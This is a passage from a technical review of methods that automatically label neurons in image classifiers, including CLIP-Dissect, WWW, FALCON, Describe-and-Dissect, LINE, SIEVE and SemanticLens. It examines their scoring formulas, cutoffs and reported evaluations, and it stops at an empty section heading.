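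The same work tested WPMI by marking extra, randomly chosen images as containing the concept. A good measure should then give the explanation a lower score. WPMI did so in only 59% of cases on real neurons, and whether it passed the test depended on its settings. It may therefore fail to penalise a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

### Judging labels in hidden layers

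For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge whether each label matched the neuron's ten most activating images. The sample was 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng interpret this as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, but an average of 0.5, for example, could equally come from "maybe" answers for every neuron. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons, while for 2.4% one said "yes" and the other "no".

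Labels fitted best in the first layer (0.815 in ResNet-50) and less well in the middle, with a low of 0.41 in the third block of the scene classifier. A larger study with paid raters found a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 and randomly chosen words an average of 2.61. Random words should have scored lower, which suggests some raters were generous or careless.

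Many of the errors come from comparing whole images. CLIP-Dissect does not use the position of the activation, so it can label a neuron that detects a pattern with the name of an object that usually has that pattern. In the first layer of a larger ResNet, it gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably detects blue, a mistake that human annotators also made. It labelled a stripe detector "zebra" and missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. The word list causes other errors. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reruns the method on resampled images, and the labels include abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

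In one experiment, Oikarinen and Weng guessed each image's class using only the label of the penultimate-layer neuron that contributed most to the predicted class. They were right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Chance accuracy is 0.1%, since there are 1,000 classes. An accurate label can still lead to a wrong guess, because a neuron that detects fins may be the one that contributes most to the prediction "goldfish".

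### Finding a breed without a picture of a dog

CIFAR-100 contains small pictures from 100 categories, none of them dogs or birds. With CIFAR-100 as the probing set, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons in ResNet-50's final layer, whereas random guessing among the 118 breeds would get about one right. It also gave the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons in that layer, and it identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

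This is possible because both lists contain graded values. A neuron for a wolf-like breed will respond somewhat more to a wolf than to a bus, and in CLIP's space a picture of a wolf is somewhat closer to the breed's name than a picture of a bus is. The second term of SoftWPMI also helps, because a word only has to fit the neuron's images better than it fits the images of other neurons. Network Dissection cannot do this, since its overlap score is 0 for any concept that the images do not contain.

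The result is good evidence that the classifier and CLIP order unfamiliar images in similar ways. However, a specific label doesn't prove that the neuron ever responded to what the label names. The other 72 dog neurons received wrong labels from the same kind of evidence, and nobody could have corrected them by looking at the top images, because those images contained no dogs. In a hidden layer, a neuron that responds to grey shapes against water might get the label "heron" in the same way. The association would then come from CLIP, and *CoSy* lists the difficulty of interpreting CLIP as a drawback of the method.

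### Declining to label a neuron

The third step always produces a best word, even for a neuron that responds to nothing describable. To avoid such labels, the analyst can leave a neuron unlabelled if its best score falls below a cutoff. Oikarinen and Weng used 0.16, the lowest cutoff for which the labels of the neurons above it had an average evaluator rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 77.8% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 69.7% of those in the scene classifier have a usable label. Labels below the cutoff still had an average rating of 0.53, so the cutoff discards many that are at least partly right.

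With $\lambda=1$, a score of 0.16 means that the word's expected product is $e^{0.16}\approx1.17$ times the layer's average, which is a modest difference. The size of this difference depends on the probing images, the word list and the other neurons, so the same cutoff may be too strict or too lenient if these change.

When the probing set lacks the right images, more labels are wrong, so a cutoff would be most useful, but the score is also worse at identifying the wrong labels. In the final-layer experiment, Oikarinen and Weng's code records how often a correct label scores higher than a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 92% with ImageNet validation images, 79% with Broden and 67% with CIFAR-100.

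In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed cutoff with each layer's mean score. They studied four vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and can combine information from all the patches starting in the first layer. Each network had 12 layers, with 768 labelled neurons in each. The average cutoff was about 0.17 for three of the networks and 0.21 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In every network, about 310 to 330 neurons per layer scored above the cutoff.

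A cutoff at the mean makes layers easier to compare, but it keeps a similar share of neurons whether the labels are good or bad. Even if every label in a layer were poor, the best of them would still pass. The method therefore cannot show that one layer is easier to interpret than another, as Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed cutoff would have kept more neurons in DINOv2.

### How the labels change with depth

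Among the neurons that passed, colours were the most common type of label in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of distinct labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in the early layers to the number in the late layers. In the first layer of one network, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most labels in the late layers occurred only once or twice.

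ResNet-50 showed much the same order. Small filters partly explain this order in a convolutional network, because an early neuron receives input from only a small part of the image. A vision transformer has no such restriction, so the similar result suggests that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones even when the architecture does not require it.

All these labels come from CLIP. As an independent check, a model trained on human ratings estimated the visual complexity of each neuron's top five images. Complexity rose with depth in three of the networks. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle, fell slightly, and rose again in the last layer. CLIP-Dissect's known errors would also make the finding harder to detect, because it tends to name simple detectors after objects, such as "zebra" for a stripe detector.

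Dorszewski and colleagues then trained three of the transformers further on narrower tasks. Their late layers generally ended up with fewer distinct labels. After training on eight types of blood cell, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, living things and activities. After training on 200 bird species, the share of colour labels rose, but the category that includes birds grew only slightly on average. Most of that growth came from the network trained with CLIP's method. The other two hardly changed, perhaps because they could already distinguish birds.

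## Averaging similarity over sampled images with WWW

WWW scores each word by averaging its CLIP similarity over a neuron's representative images and subtracting the average similarity of an empty caption. Ahn and colleagues call this score adaptive cosine similarity. WWW keeps every word that scores close to the best one, so a neuron can have several labels. It gives all the representative images equal weight, whereas CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron one label, which the top few images largely determine when the word list is long. WWW's importance scores and heatmaps use the finished labels but do not affect them.

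### The score and the cutoff

WWW puts each word into a caption template, so that "fin" becomes "a photo of fin". Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the CLIP vectors of a neuron's images, $t_j$ the vector of the caption for word $j$, and $t_0$ the vector of the template alone, "a photo of". The score of word $j$ is

$$s_j=r_j-b,\qquad r_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos(v_i,t_j),\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos(v_i,t_0).$$

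WWW keeps word $j$ if $s_j>\alpha\max_m s_m$. Ahn and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95 for whole images, so a word's score must be more than 95% of the highest score.

SemanticLens labels neurons in much the same way. Dreyer and colleagues say it differs by cropping each image to the region relevant to the neuron and by averaging the image vectors before measuring similarity, which they say reduces noise. If every image vector has length 1, however, averaging first doesn't affect the labels. The cosine between a word and the average vector $\bar v$ is then $r_j/\lVert\bar v\rVert$, so every word's similarity is divided by the same number and the words keep the same order and ratios.

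### What the subtraction changes

The template term $b$ is the same for every word, so subtracting it cannot change which word comes first. It only changes the cutoff. Word $j$ survives if $r_j-b>\alpha(r_{\max}-b)$, which rearranges to

$$r_{\max}-r_j<(1-\alpha)(r_{\max}-b).$$

Without the subtraction, the right-hand side would be $(1-\alpha)r_{\max}$. A positive $b$ therefore narrows the gap that WWW allows between a word and the best one. Here is an invented case with a template similarity of 0.22:

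| | Raw similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "fin" | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| "tail" | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| "scales" | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Cutoff at $\alpha=0.95$ | 0.285 | 0.076 |
| Labels kept | "fin", "tail" | "fin" |

The differences between the words' scores are the same in both columns. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 without the subtraction would also leave only "fin", since the cutoff would be 0.297.

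Subtracting something is still useful, because a cutoff at 95% of the best score makes sense only if zero means "no match", and CLIP's similarities have no such zero. If they were all 0.4 higher, all three words would pass the raw cutoff, although none would fit the images any better. The subtraction cancels any such constant.

It also makes the cutoff depend on how far the best word rises above the template:

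| | Clear match | Weak match | Worse than the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best raw similarity | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Template similarity | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Best score | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Cutoff | 0.076 | 0.0095 | −0.0095 |
| Gap allowed below the best word | 0.004 | 0.0005 | none |

In the middle column, the best word scores barely higher than an empty caption, and a second word is kept only if its score is within 0.0005 of the best. The neuron will probably get a single label, which looks more definite than the evidence justifies. In the last column, the best score is negative, so the threshold, at 95% of that score, is higher than the score itself. Even the best word fails, and the neuron gets no label. The same happens when the best score is exactly zero.

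Leaving such a neuron unlabelled is sensible, but this result follows from the arithmetic of negative numbers, and Ahn and colleagues do not discuss it. It should be rare with a list of 80,000 nouns, because one of them will nearly always score higher than "a photo of". It could happen more often with a short specialised list, such as the names of eight skin diseases.

### Major and minor concepts

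WWW runs these steps twice for each neuron, on whole images to find its major concepts and on crops to find its minor ones. For the crops, it lowers $\alpha$ to 0.90, which allows scores up to 10% below the best instead of 5%, so crops can produce more labels.

For a neuron that responds to fins, the whole images might give the label "tench", a freshwater fish, and the crops might give "fin". "Tench" would then be the major concept and "fin" the minor one, because the terms refer to the kind of image a label came from, not to its importance. In this example, the minor concept describes the neuron better. Ahn and colleagues' tables contain no separate scores for minor concepts, so the benefit of adding them is unknown.

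Keeping several labels might seem to help with a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Averaging works against this. Suppose that 20 of a neuron's images show mushrooms, the other 20 show coral, and the template's similarity is 0.20:

| | On mushrooms | On coral | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mushroom" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| "coral" | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
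| "nature" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The cutoff is 0.0475, so only the vague word "nature" passes. With 30 mushroom images and 10 coral images, "mushroom" scores 0.07 and "coral" scores 0.01, so only "mushroom" passes. When WWW keeps several labels, they all fit the same average almost equally well, so they are usually near-synonyms. The number of labels therefore doesn't reliably show whether a neuron is polysemantic.

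### Reading the ablation

Ahn and colleagues tested how much the template and the subtraction contribute, using the 1,000 final-layer neurons of ResNet-50. The concept set was about 80,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They compared the labels with the class names by similarity in CLIP's text space, by similarity in a separate sentence encoder, and by F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of correct names that are found.

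| | CLIP similarity | Sentence encoder | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.850 | 0.612 | 0.327 |
| Word in template | 0.855 | 0.608 | 0.336 |
| Word in template, minus empty template | 0.886 | 0.695 | 0.420 |

The template alone raised F1 by only about one standard error and slightly lowered the sentence-encoder score. Nearly all of the improvement came from the subtraction. Since the subtraction cannot put a better word first, it must help by dropping labels.

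Dropping labels raises F1 as long as the correct label remains. If a class has one correct name and a neuron has $m$ labels including that name, precision is $1/m$, recall is 1, and F1 is $2/(m+1)$. Going from two labels to one therefore raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. Dropping the weaker labels also raises the average similarity to the class name.

Ahn and colleagues suggest instead that the subtraction makes concepts less uniform and so helps WWW find more accurate ones. It does make the ratios between scores less uniform, but it does not change their differences or order. A fairer test would have chosen $\alpha$ separately for each row, because raw similarities need a stricter value than the full method to keep equally few labels. Ahn and colleagues found that F1 peaked at an $\alpha$ near 0.95 for the full method. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, might therefore be available without the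 empty template.

The supplement complicates this reading. It repeats the first row's figures for a baseline that is described as selecting the word with the highest cosine similarity. If that baseline gave only one label per neuron, it had no extra labels to drop. But Ahn and colleagues also write there that WWW beat the baselines "except for the Hit rate", the rate at which labels include the exact class name. A baseline that kept more labels would probably have more hits and a lower F1, so that remark fits the cutoff explanation better.

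### WWW against CLIP-Dissect

The main comparison again used final-layer neurons, on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on ResNet-18 trained on the scene collection Places365:

| Network and word list | F1, CLIP-Dissect | F1, WWW | Hit rate, CLIP-Dissect | Hit rate, WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
| ResNet-50, Broden | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
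| ResNet-50, WordNet | 0.365 | 0.420 | 0.456 | 0.645 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 classes | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| ResNet-18, Broden | 0.110 | 0.224 | 0.329 | 0.255 |
| ResNet-18, WordNet | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.142 |

WWW's clearest win is with WordNet on ResNet-50, where it found the exact class name for 64.5% of the neurons, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. It lost most clearly with Places365's own class names, where it also came second on both similarity measures. With WordNet on ResNet-18, its lead in F1 is smaller than the standard error, and its sentence-encoder score is slightly lower (0.500 against 0.511).

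The hit rate favours a method that keeps more labels, because each label is another chance to match. The number of labels seems to vary between rows. If a method gives one label and there is one right name, F1 is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the average F1 equals the hit rate. The two are equal for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-18, both with Places365's names and with WordNet.

With Broden, CLIP-Dissect's F1 on the same network is a third of its hit rate, which is what one right label among five would give. Ahn and colleagues may have let it name five concepts, which would have raised its hit rate and lowered its F1. If so, the Broden row is poor evidence about which method's first choice is better. The same check does not work for ResNet-50, because many ImageNet classes have several names. WWW's loss on Places365's names is easier to interpret, because WWW had fewer hits even though it could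 keep more than one label.

Some of WWW's smaller leads may not be real. Ahn and colleagues measured a hit rate of 93.3% for CLIP-Dissect with the ImageNet class names, but Oikarinen and Weng reported 95.0% for the same task. Using the 95.0% figure reduces WWW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.5. Ahn and colleagues also used F1 on final-layer neurons to study the effect of $\alpha$ and the number of images, so these results do not come from an independent test.

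WWW repeated the ImageNet comparison on a vision transformer and got almost the same numbers, such as WordNet hit rates of 0.634 and 0.460. This adds less support than it seems to, because the labelling methods received similar images from both networks. A final-layer neuron for "goldfish" responds most to goldfish in any accurate classifier.

For hidden neurons, Ahn and colleagues show examples, such as a penultimate-layer neuron that matters most for the class "tench" and is labelled "tench". They regard this kind of agreement as a sign of robust labels. Oikarinen and Weng also found that neurons joined by a large weight tend to have similar labels, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.12 between weight and label similarity over all two million weights in ResNet-50's final layer.

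*Contrastive Semantic Projection* compared SemanticLens, which uses averaging, with CLIP-Dissect on hidden layers and found no advantage for averaging. SemanticLens would choose the same best word as WWW if both used the same images and captions and the image vectors had unit length. In the test with generated images, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.9 to 4.4 points higher on two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders, though each score had a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison did not include WWW, but WWW's success with WordNet on final layers may not carry over to hidden layers.

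### Comparing words or comparing neurons

WWW and CLIP-Dissect both correct their raw scores. WWW subtracts a neuron's similarity to the empty template from its average similarity to every word, which doesn't change how the words rank for that neuron. CLIP-Dissect's mutual-information correction adjusts each word's scores by how well the word fits the layer's neurons in general, so it can change which word ranks first for a neuron.

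| | "fin" | "wildlife" | Empty template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish neuron | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Average over the layer | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

WWW gives the fish neuron scores of 0.05 for "fin" and 0.06 for "wildlife", so it selects "wildlife" and rejects "fin", which falls below the cutoff of 0.057. Subtracting the layer's averages instead gives 0.07 for "fin" and 0 for "wildlife". CLIP-Dissect uses logarithms of probabilities rather than these differences, but its correction shifts the scores in the same direction.

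CLIP-Dissect thus compares the images that activate a neuron with those that activate other neurons, while WWW does not. This comparison may help when classes look alike. Photographs of hotel rooms and dormitories both resemble "bedroom", so averaging similarity alone can give that name to several neurons, while comparing their images favours more specific names. That would explain why CLIP-Dissect does better on Places365's names, although no experiment isolates the cause.

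WWW also benefits from labelling each neuron independently of the rest of the layer, because it can label a single neuron and the label doesn't depend on which other neurons the analyst includes. CLIP-Dissect penalises a word that fits many neurons even when it is right for all of them, as "dog" could be in a network trained on more than a hundred dog breeds.

Dreyer and colleagues use WWW's template subtraction to find the neuron that best fits a given word. The subtraction does change the ranking in this task, because each neuron has its own template similarity. Suppose neuron A has a similarity of 0.30 to "fin" and 0.25 to the template, and neuron B has 0.28 and 0.20. Neuron A ranks first on raw similarity, but B ranks first after the subtraction, with 0.08 against 0.05. Dreyer and colleagues also credit the subtraction with more faithful labels. It can't change which word fits a single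 neuron best, so such a gain would have to come from something else, perhaps the threshold below which they leave a neuron unlabelled.

### FALCON and words from captions

WWW and CLIP-Dissect both score a list of words chosen in advance. FALCON, the method of Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, takes its words from captions instead. It works as follows:

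1. Collect the images that activate the neuron above a threshold, and crop each to the region that a gradient heatmap marks as responsible.
2. For each crop, use CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the internet.
3. Extract nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases, and remove empty words such as "photo" and "background".
4. Score each word and keep those above 0.08.
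5. Delete any word that also comes from the captions of similar images to which the neuron hardly responds.

The score of word $w$ is the average, over the images, of the highest similarity among that image's captions containing $w$, or 0 if none contains it:

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{p}\,C^{w}_{ip},$$

where $C^w_{ip}$ is the similarity of image $i$ to its caption $p$ if that caption contains $w$, and 0 otherwise. If matching captions have similarities of about 0.32, a word passes when it appears for more than a quarter of the images. In the example of 20 mushroom and 20 coral images, both words would score about 0.16 and survive, whereas WWW kept only "nature".

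Kalibhat and colleagues find the similar images in step 5 by leaving out the neuron in question and comparing the network's remaining values with their average over the strongly activating images. One neuron responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Other white dogs did not activate the neuron, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog". The remaining words identify the breed well, but the deleted words also describe it correctly. Captions also introduce odd phrases, such as "install banister" for a neuron that responds to staircases.

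In a user study of 115 neurons, participants saw strongly activating images beside similar images with low activations, and chose the set of words that fitted only the strongly activating ones. They chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The task depends on the kind of distinction used in step 5, which gave FALCON an advantage over methods that use no contrasting images.

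FALCON leaves most neurons without a label. Only about 20% of the final-layer neurons that Kalibhat and colleagues studied had enough strong activations, and some of those responded to images with nothing obvious in common. Pairs of neurons were often easier to interpret. For example, one neuron responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms, but the images that activated both neurons showed only morels. FALCON can label such a pair, but the label describes the combination, so it cannot simply be attached to one neuron's importance score.

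FALCON is further limited to network structures that its gradient heatmap tool supports, as Zaigrajew and colleagues note. *CoSy* could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of ResNet-18.

These limits affect FALCON's result in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, where its hit rate on ResNet-50's final layer was 0.001. Ahn and colleagues changed FALCON's threshold so that it would label most neurons, and applied it only to single neurons. Words taken from captions also seldom match an ImageNet class name exactly, and MILAN, which generates its own descriptions, had the same hit rate. FALCON still came last when labels were scored by sentence-encoder similarity, which counts related words, with 0.18 against MILAN's 0.25. FALCON therefore did badly at naming every neuron in a layer, which Kalibhat and colleagues had not designed it to do.

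## Letting language models propose labels and checking them on the neuron

A fixed word list can only supply labels that someone put on it. A list of 20,000 single words may contain "curly" and "coat" but not "curly coat", and adding every pair of words would bring it to about 200 million entries. MILAN could write its own descriptions in 2022, but people first had to describe thousands of neurons to train it. Newer methods use ready-made language models to propose labels. They then generate images of each label and measure how strongly the neuron responds.

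### Captioning the top images

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, introduced a method called Describe-and-Dissect. It has three steps:

1. Crop the top images to the regions where the neuron responds, add these crops to the probing set, and select the images and crops with the highest mean activation.
2. Caption each one with BLIP, an image-captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then simplifies the captions and proposes five labels for what most of them have in common.
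3. Generate ten images of each label with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, run them through the network, and use the neuron's responses to choose a label.

The summary in step 2 matters because a caption describes only one picture. When Bai and colleagues left the summary out, a neuron that responds to the colour orange got the label "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its images.

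Step 3 ranks all 50 generated images by activation and takes the five best ranks for each label. The labels are then placed from $r_j=1$ (best) to $r_j=5$ by the mean of these squared ranks. The final score of label $j$ is

$$(5-r_j)\,\bar s_j,$$

where $\bar s_j$ is the average CLIP similarity between the label's generated images and the neuron's top images. Suppose that a fin neuron's top images mostly show anglers, and that these are the two best of its five candidate labels:

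| | "fish fins" | "people fishing" |
|---|---|---|
| Five best ranks | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 6, 8, 9, 12 |
| Mean squared rank | 19.0 | 66.8 |
| Place | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity to the top images | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Score | 4 × 0.55 = 2.20 | 3 × 0.70 = 2.10 |

"Fish fins" wins, but "people fishing" would have won with a similarity of 0.75. The similarity term raises the scores of labels that match the whole scene, so it can partly offset the result of the test on the neuron. In practice the term made little difference. Human raters gave the labels an average of 3.93 out of 5 with it and 3.91 without it.

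### What the raters preferred

In the main evaluation, three paid workers judged labels for each of 800 neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each neuron, they saw the ten images that activated it most and four labels, rated each label from 1 to 5, and chose the best one.

| | Rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
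| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

These figures exclude 813 of the 3,000 responses, in which the worker chose a label that was not among those they had rated highest. The lead is large enough that careless answers are unlikely to explain it. But the workers judged how well a label fitted the top images, and Describe-and-Dissect writes its labels by summarising captions of such images. A vague label can fit all ten images without identifying what activates the neuron. Describe-and-Dissect sometimes gives such labels. For example, it labelled one neuron with no clear theme "patterned items".

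The same limitation makes it hard to judge step 3. Taking the first of the five candidates gave an average rating of 3.84, and using generated images to choose among them raised it only to 3.97. The generated images are meant to expose coincidences in the top images, but raters who see only those top images can't recognise a coincidence.

It is also unclear how much the free wording helps. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with the closest of 20,000 common words, the final layer's average similarity to the class names fell only from 0.760 to 0.758. They found single words much more limiting in earlier layers, but support this with examples rather than ratings. A better language model might help, since GPT-4 Turbo raised the similarity from 0.638 to 0.761 on 26 final-layer neurons. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.760 over all 1,000 neurons, so those 26 may have been unusual.

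### Proposing labels in rounds

Describe-and-Dissect generates its five candidates only once, so step 3 can't help if all of them are wrong. LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the neuron's responses to guide further proposals. It starts with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeps the five whose images activate the neuron most, and adds five others at random. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images for each label, and the neuron's mean activation on them is the label's score.

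In each of ten rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the labels and their scores and proposes a new label, which LINE scores in the same way. LINE never gives the language model the neuron's top images. After the last round, the language model proposes one more label that summarises the top three, and LINE returns the highest-scoring label. LINE needs only these two models and the neuron's activations, not a captioning model or the network's gradients.

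For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best label. Its other proposals included "weighted axis" (0.16) and "iron" (0.23), and in three of the ten rounds it repeated labels already on the scoreboard. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The language model's justification for it was that weightlifting and pool both involve a table. The neuron may respond to pool tables for a separate reason, but the search focused on labels related to weights and did not test this.

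Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with other methods on 100 late-layer neurons from each of six networks. One rival, INVERT, uses labelled images and chooses the concept whose presence best separates high activations from low ones. The main measure was the probability that a generated image of the label activates the neuron more than a random natural image does, so 0.5 is chance:

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
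|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A bug in the cropping code affected Describe-and-Dissect on the last two networks, both vision transformers. Even on the other four, Describe-and-Dissect did worse than CLIP-Dissect, although human raters had clearly preferred its labels. Broad labels could explain both results, because they fit the top images, but images generated from them often lack the detail the neuron responds to.

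LINE has an advantage in this test because it chooses labels by a similar measure, using the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test without generated images. They used SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to measure how well each natural image matched the label, and correlated this with the neuron's activation. The averages over all six networks show what each part of LINE contributes:

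| | Generated-image test | Correlation on natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Best starting label | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with another image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE's top three labels joined by "and" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The rounds of proposals clearly improve the result with generated images but hardly change the correlation. All the correlations are weak, partly because SigLIP's similarities imperfectly measure whether a concept is present. Joining three labels helps much more than the rounds do, which suggests that a single label misses much of what these neurons respond to.

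CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both had a correlation of 0.024, so LINE's lead over them does not depend entirely on generated images. Its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is less certain, because on the four convolutional networks, where the bug did not apply, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056.

The language model supplied the best label for only about 25% of the neurons, and an ImageNet class name remained the best for the rest. A fixed list can therefore be adequate for most late-layer neurons if its words suit the network, at least by LINE's own score.

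### Rejecting labels that fail

LINE always returns its highest-scoring label, even if the score is poor. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to reject labels. Its method, SIEVE, first keeps only neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. It crops each neuron's top 20 images to the most active region and groups similar crops into clusters. For each cluster, it picks the two concepts with the highest average CLIP similarity.

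These concepts come from a fixed list, so SIEVE does not solve the vocabulary problem. But its clusters help with polysemantic neurons, because it can label mushrooms and coral separately, while WWW's averaging kept only "nature".

To check a label, SIEVE generates a set of images $G$ from it and computes the activation rate,

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\mathbf 1\{a_k(x)>T_k\},$$

where $T_k$ is the activation that only 1% of the probing images exceed. The rate is thus the share of generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as its top 1% of natural images. SIEVE rejects every label whose rate is below the average for all labels.

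Neuron 162 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both based on its top images. Images generated from "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards". This is good evidence that a curly coat is the better label. But 0.26 is 26 times the rate for random probing images. Some of the generated pictures of beards may have shown curly-coated dogs, or the neuron may respond weakly to beards as well.

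Ji and colleagues do not report how many labels failed, but their averages for ResNet-50 imply a minimum. The average activation rate was 72.9% without the check and 86.3% with it. If both figures started from the same labels, at least 16% of the labels must have failed, which is the share if every rejected label had a rate of zero. If the rejected labels averaged 40%, the share would be 29%. Because the cutoff is the average, almost any set of labels will include some that fail, however good the set is.

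SIEVE's 86.3% is about 1.5 times CLIP-Dissect's 57.9%, and Ji and colleagues present this ratio as their main result. However, they removed low-scoring labels before averaging only for SIEVE. Without this step, SIEVE's average is 72.9%, about 1.26 times CLIP-Dissect's. Even this smaller lead may be partly due to SIEVE skipping neurons that are hard to label.

### Searching and auditing neurons with SemanticLens

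SemanticLens, by Dreyer and colleagues, lets an analyst check whether a network uses a concept such as watermarks without labelling every neuron. The analyst searches the neurons' average CLIP vectors with a text or an image. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" found one neuron that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributed to predictions of "steel drum", which suggests that the network associates the instrument with the people who play it in the training photographs.

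The vectors also make it possible to compare networks whose neurons have no labels. If $\vartheta$ is a neuron's vector in network $M$ and $\vartheta'$ is one in network $N$, the similarity from $M$ to $N$ is

$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\vartheta\in M}\max_{\vartheta'\in N}\cos(\vartheta,\vartheta').$$

This measure finds the closest match in $N$ for each neuron in $M$ and averages how closely they match. Swapping $M$ and $N$ can change the value, for example if $N$ has counterparts for every neuron in $M$ but also many other neurons. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that the less extensively trained one used a mop-like concept to recognise both mops and komondors, while the more extensively trained one had a concept specific to komondors.

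SemanticLens takes its labels from a preset list, but it leaves a neuron unlabelled if no label fits better than an empty text. In an audit of the class "ox", people inspected the unlabelled neurons and found some that responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen.

The most detailed audit was of a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin images and wrote two lists of concepts. One contained medically relevant signs, such as an asymmetric lesion, a ragged border and a blue-white veil. The other contained features that should not affect the diagnosis, such as hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin. They scored a neuron's alignment with each list as its highest similarity to any concept on the list, minus its similarity to the empty text.

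The audit found neurons for both relevant and irrelevant concepts. Among the irrelevant ones, neuron 403 responded to rulers, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. Relevance scores for individual predictions showed that red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer because the neurons' labels named irrelevant features. In the second, they retrained the network after removing affected images and pasting artificial rulers, plasters and red tints onto others at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on images without such features, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

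The repairs differed much more on images with added artefacts. Even with the 40 neurons removed, a red tint lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, and only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity. The labels had helped find a real problem, but other neurons also contributed to it. The drop in accuracy is also surprising, because if red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should make the network more likely to classify these images correctly. The artificial tint may have affected the network differently from naturally red skin.

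### The cost and the new errors

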